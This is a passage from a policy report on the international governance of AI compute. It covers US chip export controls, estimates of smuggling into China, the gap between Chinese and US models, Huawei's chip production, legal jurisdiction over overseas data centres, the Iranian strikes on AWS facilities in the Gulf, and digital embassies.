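The International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank, by contrast, is meant for countries that can pay for fuel but cannot find a willing seller. The agency's board approved the bank in 2010, and low-enriched uranium for power reactors arrived at its store in Kazakhstan in 2019. The bank holds about 90 tonnes, enough to fill the core of one large reactor. Donors, including the United States, the European Union and the UAE, paid about $150 million to set it up.

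A country can buy from the bank at the market price if exceptional circumstances cut off its supply and it cannot get fuel elsewhere. It must have a full inspection agreement with the agency, and the agency must have found no diversion of the country's nuclear material. The conditions do not include the supplier's political opinion of the buyer. Some developing countries feared at first that the bank would become an excuse to deny them their own enrichment plants. The calls in Geneva for the capacity to develop AI as well as use it reflect a similar worry.

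The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a reserve of uranium at its fuel bank in Kazakhstan. Stockpiling AI chips in the same way would work poorly because they would be obsolete within a few years. It would make more sense to reserve computing time in working data centres, which a country that lost its supplier could rent if it met conditions agreed in advance. But the IAEA owns its uranium outright, whereas advanced chips remain under American jurisdiction even when they change owners. Kazakhstan would need American permission to host an equivalent for chips under the 2023 licensing rules, to which the US Bureau of Industry and Security has largely returned.

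### China's organisation

China offers developing countries another organization to join. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos among the founding members and describes the organization as an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Arab 48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) also names Brazil, Russia, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian members. Nothing since the signing ceremony in July indicates that the agreement has entered into force.

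Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's summary of the agreement mentions no fund, shared data centre or promise of chips. China is short of advanced chips, so it would struggle to supply other members on a large scale. It could more easily offer models, because Chinese developers publish many of theirs for anyone to run. A country could use these without US or Chinese permission, but it would still need hardware to run them.

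Brazil and Indonesia are also two of the five countries that the United States added to its licence list in November 2026, though nothing suggests that it was punishing them for joining. The organisation now clearly appeals to both governments as a way to avoid depending on one supplier.

### Money and licences

Most countries can currently buy advanced American chips for ordinary use without a licence, so the fund could already equip many of its intended recipients if it had the money and could find chips during the shortage. Each purchase for a country on the licence list would need American approval, and embargoed countries would probably be refused regardless of who paid. The Cairo Review mentions Lebanon, Libya and Syria among the Middle Eastern countries that the controls have affected.

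The list can also change partway through a programme, since Guterres envisages programmes of two to four years and BIS can change its rules within days. A new administration could also bring back national caps like those in the Diffusion Rule.

Regional pools would be especially vulnerable to American rules, which often become stricter as clusters grow. The anti-clustering software in the March 2026 draft would have prevented the sharing that makes a small budget useful. The United States withdrew the draft, but the November rule's limit of about 750 H100s would still apply if a pool served a company from a country under an American arms embargo.

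Renting from a cloud company avoids the purchase but makes the recipient easier to cut off. The Cairo Review points out that a government cannot recall a chip after export, while a provider can close an account immediately, and that companies tend to apply export rules more strictly than the law requires. When the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign users in June 2026, those users could not have bought access at any price.

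A licence exemption for the fund's recipients would solve much of this. BIS has already exempted named organisations in the UAE, and it could do the same for computing centres that agreed to check their users and admit inspectors. For a few hundred chips per country, the security risk would be small. But the US government could withdraw the exemption as easily as it granted it. A guarantee like the fuel bank's would require the United States to give up some of that discretion. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

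## Do unilateral controls achieve their aim?

Supporters of clubs argue that controls last only if other supplier states share them. The American controls on AI chips since October 2022 are the best available test, because Washington has mostly decided them alone. They are meant to keep China from getting enough compute to match the best American AI. How well they work depends on how many chips get through, how far they hold China back and how fast they push it to build substitutes. Success on one count doesn't guarantee success on the others, since China could smuggle in many chips and still be far behind, and a large American lead could shrink if the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking.

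### Smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. For the first, it listed the publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 in which chips left the legal supply chain, totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to allow for undiscovered cases. The result depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists discover a quarter of the trade, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.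 This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second estimate multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. Based on journalists' interviews with sellers, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer and gets a median of 700,000 chips.

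Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and a ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took many of its assumptions about dealers from CNAS, so the three would share any error in those assumptions. Two cases, involving Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for nearly 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations.

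Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The alleged Supermicro shipments were worth $2.5 billion and contained about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same price, the missing $3.2 billion would come to:

3.2 ÷ 2.5 × 141,000 ≈ 180,000 H100-equivalents

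Trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, and not every server contains AI chips. Still, the gap between the Malaysian and Chinese records is large, and it is what one would expect if smugglers hid shipments from Malaysian customs but Chinese customs recorded them.

### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed affair

Under the Trump administration, US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. The indictment traces $510 million worth to China in April and May 2025. Anews reports that in one case, smugglers allegedly used hairdryers to loosen the serial-number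 labels on real servers and moved the labels to dummy machines.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power. Press reports cited by Epoch AI say that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but that Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as possible smuggling, though its model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

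The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officers inspected it together, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Large shipments of Nvidia chips nevertheless continued to reach a Malaysian subsidiary for eight months, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given it permission to supply Megaspeed. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* reports that when Indonesian police raided another subsidiary in 2026, they found server racks without their processors.

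Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion. The Justice Department confirmed a criminal investigation in November 2026 but announced no charges against the company. If the allegations are true, the case reflects worse on the controls than an undetected scheme would, because officials had suspected the company for at least a year before the last reported shipments.

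Megaspeed also had a legal business with Chinese customers. The largest was the technology group Alibaba, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Renting chips located outside China to Alibaba was generally lawful at the time.

### Rented chips

Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of its smuggling estimate, but they may now matter more than smuggled ones. According to ServerNews, a Russian technology site, the Institute for Progress estimated in 2026 that Chinese companies could use a total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including about 1 million rented from foreign cloud services. The think tank expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented, so renting would supply more than two-fifths of the growth.

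Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* adds that the Institute for Progress attributes another fifth of China's supply to smuggling. Together, rented and smuggled chips come to:

1.0 million + 0.2 × 4.6 million ≈ 1.9 million H100-equivalents

That is about two-fifths of all the AI compute China could use, which is why the US rule of November 2026 covers both renting and the countries through which smugglers send chips.

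The rule is already affecting Chinese developers' plans. Tencent's president told analysts that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly, and Alibaba expects to train more of its models on chips from its own subsidiary. Both companies probably have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are more exposed because they make no profit and need new models to attract investors. A consultant quoted by the Hindustan Times thinks middlemen may still find computing power to lease in countries such as Japan and Kazakhstan.

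### How far behind China is

The United States has received roughly seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, and its lead is growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that uses Epoch AI's data, puts the American share of new supply at 60 to 63 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. The Institute for Progress calculates an American lead of about 16 to 1, but it compares only the compute available for training.

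The difference between the countries' best models is much smaller. Analysts usually measure it as the number of months since the best American model had the same ability as the best Chinese model today. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, ran its own tests on DeepSeek's V4 Pro. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own assessment of V4. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* describes a study by the UK's AI Security Institute.

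| Who made the estimate | What they compared | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models of each country since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek | V4 and the best models available | 3 to 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Chinese models with downloadable weights and the best closed models, 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |

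CAISI and DeepSeek assessed the same model family, but their results differed by at least two months, and each had an interest in its own answer. Rankings also change quickly when new models come out. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was third in the world on one widely used ranking in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, after several American releases, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

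Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index describes the United States and China as close to parity, with a gap of 2.7 per cent between their top models. This is compatible with a lag of several months. If the best American score rose by 5 per cent a year, for example, 2.7 per cent would equal about six and a half months of American progress.

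More recent assessments suggest the lag may grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts it at up to nine months, and CFR notes that American companies now use their own AI to develop their next models faster.

A lag of six or seven months is surprisingly short for a country with a sixteenth of the training compute. Egan's estimate that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months allows a rough comparison. In a year, better methods multiply what a chip can do by 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. If China's supply also grew 1.9-fold, as the Institute for Progress expected before the November rule, its effective compute would grow about 5.4-fold. To match today's best American model from a sixteenth of the compute, China would need:

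log 16 ÷ log 5.4 ≈ 1.6 years, or about 20 months

This is about three times the actual lag. Part of the difference may arise because several American companies divide their country's compute among them, so no single model gets the full benefit. Another likely reason is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress considers distillation a key factor in China's success, while China rejects American accusations that its developers do this aggressively and maliciously. Distillation requires access to an American model but relatively few chips, so chip controls do little to prevent it.

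We also can't infer from the seven-month lag how much the controls have achieved, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them. The clearest evidence of their effect comes from individual developers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, and Tencent now expects delays too. The controls do slow Chinese developers, but these examples can't show how much of the lag is due to them.

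### Chinese substitutes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's number. But Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its 2026 output will be equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. That is only a third more than Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

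Even this output depends on foreign parts. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI breaks down the 2026 production by the source of its memory:

- 750,000 chips with a slower type of memory, probably from the Chinese manufacturer CXMT
- 430,000 chips with Korean memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by 2025
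- 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 chips with newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory

About a third of the chips therefore need stockpiled or smuggled memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT has started making a newer generation of high-bandwidth memory, but only a fifth of that memory is usable. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its computing output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire argues that Huawei cannot catch up and that the United States should keep its controls.

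Chinese chips are also expensive for the computing power they provide. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about $79,000 each. Colossus 2's capital cost was $32,200 per H100-equivalent.

Huawei is doing much better within China. It had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about twice its share two years earlier. The bank UBS expects Chinese manufacturers to supply nearly 90 per cent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. This is consistent with Epoch AI's forecast, because Chinese companies could supply almost the whole domestic market while China still had far less compute than the United States.

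Some claims of independence from American chips are also overstated. Huawei said that its systems would support DeepSeek's V4, and Reuters reported that Huawei chips were used for some of the training. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" includes the very expensive first stage and much cheaper later ones, and that Huawei did not specify which stage used its chips.

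### Why China is not buying the H200

The US government began allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, but few of the chips seem to have reached Chinese customers. The Hindustan Times reports that Beijing has effectively blocked imports to make companies buy Chinese chips, and that many H200s are said to be in storage in Hong Kong. Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China before it reportedly moved production capacity to newer chips for American customers, according to the Institute for Progress.

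Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's weaker H20 chip and had bought almost $18 billion worth before the US restricted it in April 2025. Washington lifted that restriction in July 2025, but Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20 and another reduced-performance Nvidia chip.

This weakens the argument that selling American chips to China will keep it dependent on them. Beijing can refuse the chips whenever it thinks Huawei needs customers, and let some in when the shortage becomes too severe. The American controls probably made Beijing more determined to replace foreign chips, but relaxing them has not made it stop trying.

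### Rare earths as a countermeasure

China can also retaliate with controls of its own. In 2025 it cut off shipments to the United States of rare earths and magnets, which American manufacturers need and cannot quickly replace. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart the shipments.

The two governments later agreed a trade truce, under which China also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026 and that the next deadline for extending the truce was 10 January. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November chip rule, but Xi Jinping gave Trump an unusually warm welcome in Shenzhen the same week.

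The 2025 episode shows that the United States must consider China's reaction even when it sets chip controls alone, because keeping them in force may mean accepting a shortage of minerals. American officials could reduce this weakness by developing other mineral supplies, which is one purpose of Pax Silica.

### Failed controls or weak enforcement?

Critics and supporters of the controls largely agree on the facts above but disagree about what they mean. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that the controls alone will largely fail, because of smuggling and because AI ability no longer depends on hardware as much as the policy assumes. Anthropic, which would benefit commercially from tighter controls because it competes with Chinese developers, argues that the United States and its allies have a strong lead and mainly need to avoid helping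 China catch up. The Institute for Progress also wants stricter limits on renting and smuggling.

The smuggling gives some support to the case for enforcement. According to Epoch AI, buyers in China may pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price for a smuggled server, which suggests that Huawei cannot supply anything as good. But the same premium gives smugglers a reason to keep trying after every arrest. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that China could not keep up without American help. That would be a reason to close the gaps in the controls, but it does not prove that anyone can.

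The November rule should provide better evidence. If renting and smuggling fall and Chinese models then drop further behind, weak enforcement was the main problem. If Chinese companies lose much of this supply but their models stay six or seven months behind, hardware matters less than supporters of the controls think. If the chips keep arriving despite serious enforcement, the controls may be impossible to enforce at an acceptable cost.

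The lag alone won't show whether the controls are working, because it would also widen if American companies succeeded in stopping distillation. Comparing Chinese developers would help. Alibaba and ByteDance have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while Moonshot and Z.ai have much smaller reserves. A crackdown on distillation should affect all four, so if Moonshot and Z.ai fell behind the other two, the shortage of chips would be the likelier cause. The price of smuggled chips would also be useful evidence. It should rise if enforcement reduces supply, although it would also rise if Chinese companies that could no longer rent chips abroad tried to buy them at home. Stockpiles could delay any of these effects for months.

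There is also no agreed measure of success. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large the American lead over China should be and getting no clear answer. If the aim is the largest possible lead, supporters can always call for tighter controls. But a government that wanted a year for safety testing could already see that a seven-month lead was too short.

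### What agreement among suppliers could have changed

Wider agreement would have helped most with parts and machinery. Huawei used processors from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea, and it would have had fewer parts to stockpile if both governments had adopted matching controls earlier and enforced them strictly. Huawei's Chinese chipmaker, SMIC, cannot make chips as dense as TSMC's without extreme ultraviolet machines from the Dutch company ASML. Epoch AI expects TSMC's leading process to fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC's through 2030. Keeping ASML's machines out of China is probably the most effective control on Chinese AI hardware, and it depends on Dutch licensing as well as American pressure.

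Agreement among suppliers would have made less difference to finished Nvidia chips. The United States already had jurisdiction over them and could have restricted renting them years earlier on its own. Distillation would also have continued, since it does not require Chinese developers to obtain the chips.

The countries that matter most for stopping smuggling are the ones the chips pass through, even if they don't make AI chips themselves. Malaysia's customs service could compare its export records with China's import records, and Singapore's police have already helped to inspect Megaspeed. American investigators cannot search a warehouse in either country without its government's cooperation.

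## Does the location of a data centre decide who controls it?

Having Nvidia's chips on its soil has given Malaysia little control over them. The government can search any warehouse in Johor, but it may not know which ones to search. On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament that officials did not know who was importing the chips. He had asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

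Many governments assume that location gives them power. American officials have tried to keep the largest training sites at home or in closely allied countries, and the Gulf states offer land, energy and money to attract data centres. Whether location does give a government power depends on who else has a claim on the same data centre.

### Three legal claims on one building

A data centre comes under the law of the country where it stands, because a state may regulate what happens on its territory. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that host governments may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it runs a site. Even close allies may use these powers in ways that the US government dislikes.

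A state may also regulate its own companies when they work abroad. Both the United States and China can order their companies to hand over data, wherever the companies store it. An American cloud company operating in Frankfurt therefore has to obey both German and American law.

The export licence also gives the United States some control over the chips themselves, and the November 2026 rule extends that control to later uses. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule binds even chip holders who took no part in the original sale.

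This last claim is the newest, and the easiest to challenge in court when the operator is not American. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the seller ships nothing to the user. It also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests that it doubted it already had them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore describes the rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority. But few operators are likely to sue, because one that keeps serving Chinese companies above the limit without a licence risks losing access to future chips, and winning in court would not oblige Nvidia to sell it any.

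### The study of 775 data centres

Maps of AI computing, such as the Oxford census of cloud regions, usually list each site under the country where it stands. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) looks instead at who runs the sites.

The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries during 2024, first with the AI search tool Perplexity, then with Google and trade databases when it returned nothing clear. People checked every entry against news reports, official announcements or industry publications. The final list had 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. A company counted as the operator if it ran the site or sold cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

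American companies ran 18 per cent of the projects, which accounted for 48 per cent of the investment. For projects described as having AI uses, the American share of investment was 56 per cent. Chinese companies had 5 per cent of total investment, most of it inside China. The study puts the foreign-run share of investment at about 53 per cent, but it counts Chinese companies' sites in China as foreign-run. Without them, the share is about 49 per cent.

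Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the investment. The American share of the whole sample could therefore be anywhere from 48 per cent, if none of those sites is American, to 84 per cent if all of them are. Among sites with a known operator it is:

48 ÷ (100 − 36) = 75 per cent

The sample may also over-represent American companies. The search query covered national computing projects and specifically mentioned deals with large companies, so it was more likely to find a well-publicised Microsoft partnership than a small local firm's server hall. The list stops in September 2024, before the large Gulf projects.

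To estimate how much of the world's computing the United States could reach through territory or operators, the study assumes that 54 per cent of capacity is on American soil and that investment abroad is a fair guide to computing power:

54 + (46 × 0.48) ≈ 76 per cent

This figure is rough because the 54 per cent comes from a count of the largest cloud companies' data centres, which do much besides AI. It also estimates only legal reach. To exercise control, a government also needs a way to enforce its orders, a company willing to obey them and, often, an agreement with the host country. Some operators know little about the work done at their sites. The American company Equinix, for instance, mainly rents space and power to customers who bring their own machines.

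The study found more than $10 billion of projects without a known American or Chinese operator in countries such as South Korea, India, South Africa and Taiwan. American operator law does not seem to reach these countries, but American chip licences probably reach most of them. Every AI project whose chips the researchers could identify used at least some American designs. American companies also had some role, often as suppliers, in 93 per cent of AI investment.

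### A Microsoft site near Abu Dhabi

Suppose Microsoft owns and runs a data centre near Abu Dhabi, filled with Nvidia chips that TSMC made in Taiwan. The United Arab Emirates, Taiwan and the United States each have some power over the data centre, and the United States has it through both Microsoft and the Nvidia chips.

| Government | What it could lawfully do | What it could physically do |
|---|---|---|
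| UAE, as host | Set conditions for permits, demand data, order changes to how the site runs | Enter the building, cut the power, seize the chips |
| United States, through Microsoft | Order Microsoft to hand over data or drop a customer | Nothing on site without Emirati consent, though Microsoft could shut systems down remotely |
| United States, through the chips | Forbid certain uses, fine violators, end Microsoft's licence exemption | Stop new deliveries, but not retrieve installed chips |
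| Taiwan, where TSMC made the chips | Restrict TSMC's exports | Stop new deliveries from its factories |

Taiwan made the installed chips but has the least power over them. The United States can still control their use through the foreign direct product rule.

The two stronger governments could easily come into conflict. Washington might order Microsoft to cut off an Emirati bank while Abu Dhabi ordered it to continue service. Microsoft would probably obey Washington, since most of its staff and property are in the United States. The UAE could respond by seizing the site. It would have thousands of working chips, and G42 has engineers who could run them, but it would lose Microsoft's software and support. The hardware might remain useful for a few years, but Washington would be very unlikely to let the UAE buy replacements.

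The data centre therefore needs both governments' cooperation to work as intended, and either could prevent that by withdrawing it. Brookings worries that if American AI came to depend on a few huge foreign sites, host governments such as the UAE's could threaten those sites during a dispute, and moving the work elsewhere would take years.

If G42 ran the site instead of Microsoft, the UAE would be both the host and the operator's home state, and Washington would have only its hold over the chips. If G42 met the American condition that it become a "U.S. company", Washington would gain a second claim on G42's data centres, as the operator's home government, even though their location would not change.

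### The attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centres

A government with no legal claim to a data centre can still destroy it. On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain by striking near it. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes AWS describing structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

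AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", groups of one or more data centres, so that customers who keep copies in several zones can survive a fire or power cut in one. In Bahrain, the first zone went down in March, and AWS began advising customers to move their work to other regions. Most had left by the time a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. AWS said the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand, according to the Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Iranian state media later claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed the Bahrain site, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

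In September, AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still repairing the other two zones. Customers with copies in another country could start again from those.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they struck the Bahrain site because it supplied intelligence to the US military, EnterpriseAM reports. If that was the real reason, the operator's nationality helped make the building a target. But Bahrain also hosts an American naval base, and Iran attacked other Gulf states with American bases too.

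Owners can protect data centres with thicker walls, underground halls, drone jamming and air defences. Brookings doubts that even these would reliably stop a long campaign of cheap drones, which could also attack the power supply outside. An enemy could also disrupt a data centre without hitting the building, by damaging the cables that connect it to users. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* notes that damage to four undersea cables in the Red Sea in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

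The Gulf states are still building data centres. The Middle East has about 1 gigawatt of capacity in operation, 2.2 gigawatts under construction and 12 in planning, according to figures cited by EnterpriseAM. Mohammed Soliman, of the Middle East Institute, thinks the region can learn from Ukraine, which has kept expanding its computing capacity under Russian attack.

The losses show the risk of keeping all of a country's data at home. Doing so protects a government's records from foreign courts and police, but one war could erase them. As Jesse Marks, who advises on the region, put it to EnterpriseAM, "where do you move your workload?" Amazon could at least offer its customers space on other continents, but a state with a single national data centre has no such network.

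### Digital embassies

A state can store data abroad and keep it under its own law by using a digital embassy, a computing site whose host country agrees to give up some of its usual legal powers.

Estonia, which runs most public services online, began planning for the loss of its servers after cyberattacks in 2007. It signed an agreement with Luxembourg in June 2017 and now keeps copies of its land, population and business registers in a data centre in Betzdorf. The agreement, reprinted as *Luxembourg Info Agreement* (2022), makes the rooms holding these copies "inviolable" and exempts them from search and seizure. No Luxembourg official may enter or look at the data without Estonia's approval, according to Euronews (2019).

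Estonia keeps servers in rooms leased from Luxembourg, which has promised by treaty to stay out. Estonia could have relied instead on the Vienna Convention, which protects ordinary embassies, but nobody knew whether a court would treat servers as an embassy. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* quotes Estonia's Laura Kask as saying that the country did not want to be the first to find out. Estonia's chief information officer at the time called the site "our territory, our jurisdiction". That is a slight overstatement, because Luxembourg could still physically enter the rooms, although doing so would break its treaty with a fellow member of the EU and NATO.

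Other countries want to apply the idea to AI. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026) describes a Bahraini law of 2018 that lets foreign states apply their own law to approved cloud services in Bahrain. Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 with three kinds of site:

- A private hub, which a foreign state uses under its own law alone.
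- An extended hub, where an operator runs work under that state's law for itself or its users.
- A virtual hub, where a commercial provider serves foreign customers under the law of a state they choose.

The draft was still not law in May 2026. No Gulf state has its own digital embassy abroad, though the UAE has shown the most interest. Marks calls it "a big ask" for a host to accept sensitive work that it is not allowed to inspect. The guest also takes a risk, because whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it.

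These arrangements remove only the host country's claim. Suppose Kenya's tax authority rented a virtual hub in Riyadh from Amazon. Kenyan law would govern the data and Saudi officials could not touch it, but the American government could still order Amazon to hand it over, and American licence rules would still apply to any advanced chips. Tayara, who supports the Saudi plan, describes this dependence in *Saudi Arabia is pioneering the data center embassy model*, praising the American company Groq for starting operations in the kingdom 51 days after signing a contract, a schedule that required American export clearance. Estonia is less dependent on the United States because storing registers does not require AI chips.

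Each agreement so far has needed its own negotiation. To speed this up, the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain published a common framework in May 2026, *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty*. It groups the terms under five headings: political commitment, legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operating rules. The host and guest states would agree in advance on immunities and how to settle disputes, and an independent body, such as a joint commission, could review every request for access. The guest would encrypt its data without giving an intermediary the keys, and have a tested plan for moving out. The host would also promise that, for a limited period, it would not displace the guest when local demand rises.

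The framework is a voluntary reference. Participants in a Forum session, including Malaysia's digital minister and a Swiss state secretary, discussed it as a possible "Vienna Convention for digital embassies", according to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI*, but states would have to sign it for it to become a convention. Encryption is probably its most useful part, since it protects the guest's data even if the host breaks its commitments. Encryption does not protect data centres from missiles, however, and AWS lost a whole region in Bahrain, one of the first countries to let foreign law apply to cloud customers.

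### Malaysia's disclosure rules

Malaysia has power over the data centres on its territory but lacks the information to use it. It has approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 were operating in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The government plans to make data centres disclose their operators, locations, electricity use and imports of AI chips. A data centre bill should reach Parliament in 2027.

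Malaysia already controls re-exports of advanced American chips, but buying them for use inside the country is legal. When reporters asked about Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Johari said he could not see which law would allow an investigation if the company had bought chips for its own data centres (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). Less than two weeks later, he said agencies were checking the company.

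The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the planned chip disclosure will cover only chips under US export controls. An operator with a hall full of Huawei processors would not have to declare them. Malaysia would be using its own law mainly to help enforce US law. Johari told operators that anyone who wants American chips has to follow American rules, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that the Malaysian government has also promised to tell operators not to serve companies on the US blacklist.

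Malaysia has good reason to cooperate with the United States. Data centres and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion of investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, and many would be worth little without American chips. But the United States also needs help from Malaysian customs officers, which gives Malaysia something to bargain with.

Disclosure may still leave gaps. Many operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and those that rent out only space and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

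A host can also secure rights by contract before construction starts. NYU DRI's *The AI Race Beyond Chips* cites research on 46 announced African AI projects, worth $12.7 billion, which found that a few global technology companies mostly kept control of the computing. The article argues that financing and operating agreements settle who gets capacity, at what price and under whose data rules. A government has the most leverage over these terms while a company still needs its land and power.

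### What international siting rules could cover

Governments could agree to notify one another of large data centres, including the location, the operator and the number of advanced chips. Existing and planned rules mostly require reporting to only one government. Malaysia's disclosures would go to the Malaysian government, while exporters' monthly reports on chips for US-owned sites in Malaysia go to BIS, which may soon hold part of the list that Johari asked for. A shared register, like the one Belfield proposes for chips, would give both governments the same information.

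Common security standards could set minimum protection against theft, sabotage and spying. The United States set similar standards on its own in 2024, when BIS began offering advance approval to foreign data centres that met strict physical and computer security requirements. Approved sites could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule abolished the scheme for data centres. The World Economic Forum's framework calls for independent audits, but only for states that choose to use it.

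Dispersal rules would keep too much computing from gathering in one place. EuroHPC's waiting period for countries that already host a top supercomputer has this effect, although its purpose is to share the benefits around Europe. The Diffusion Rule's limit on how much computing an approved American company could place in any one foreign country would have had a similar effect, but BIS never enforced it. MacAskill's proposed joint project would put half its compute outside the United States.

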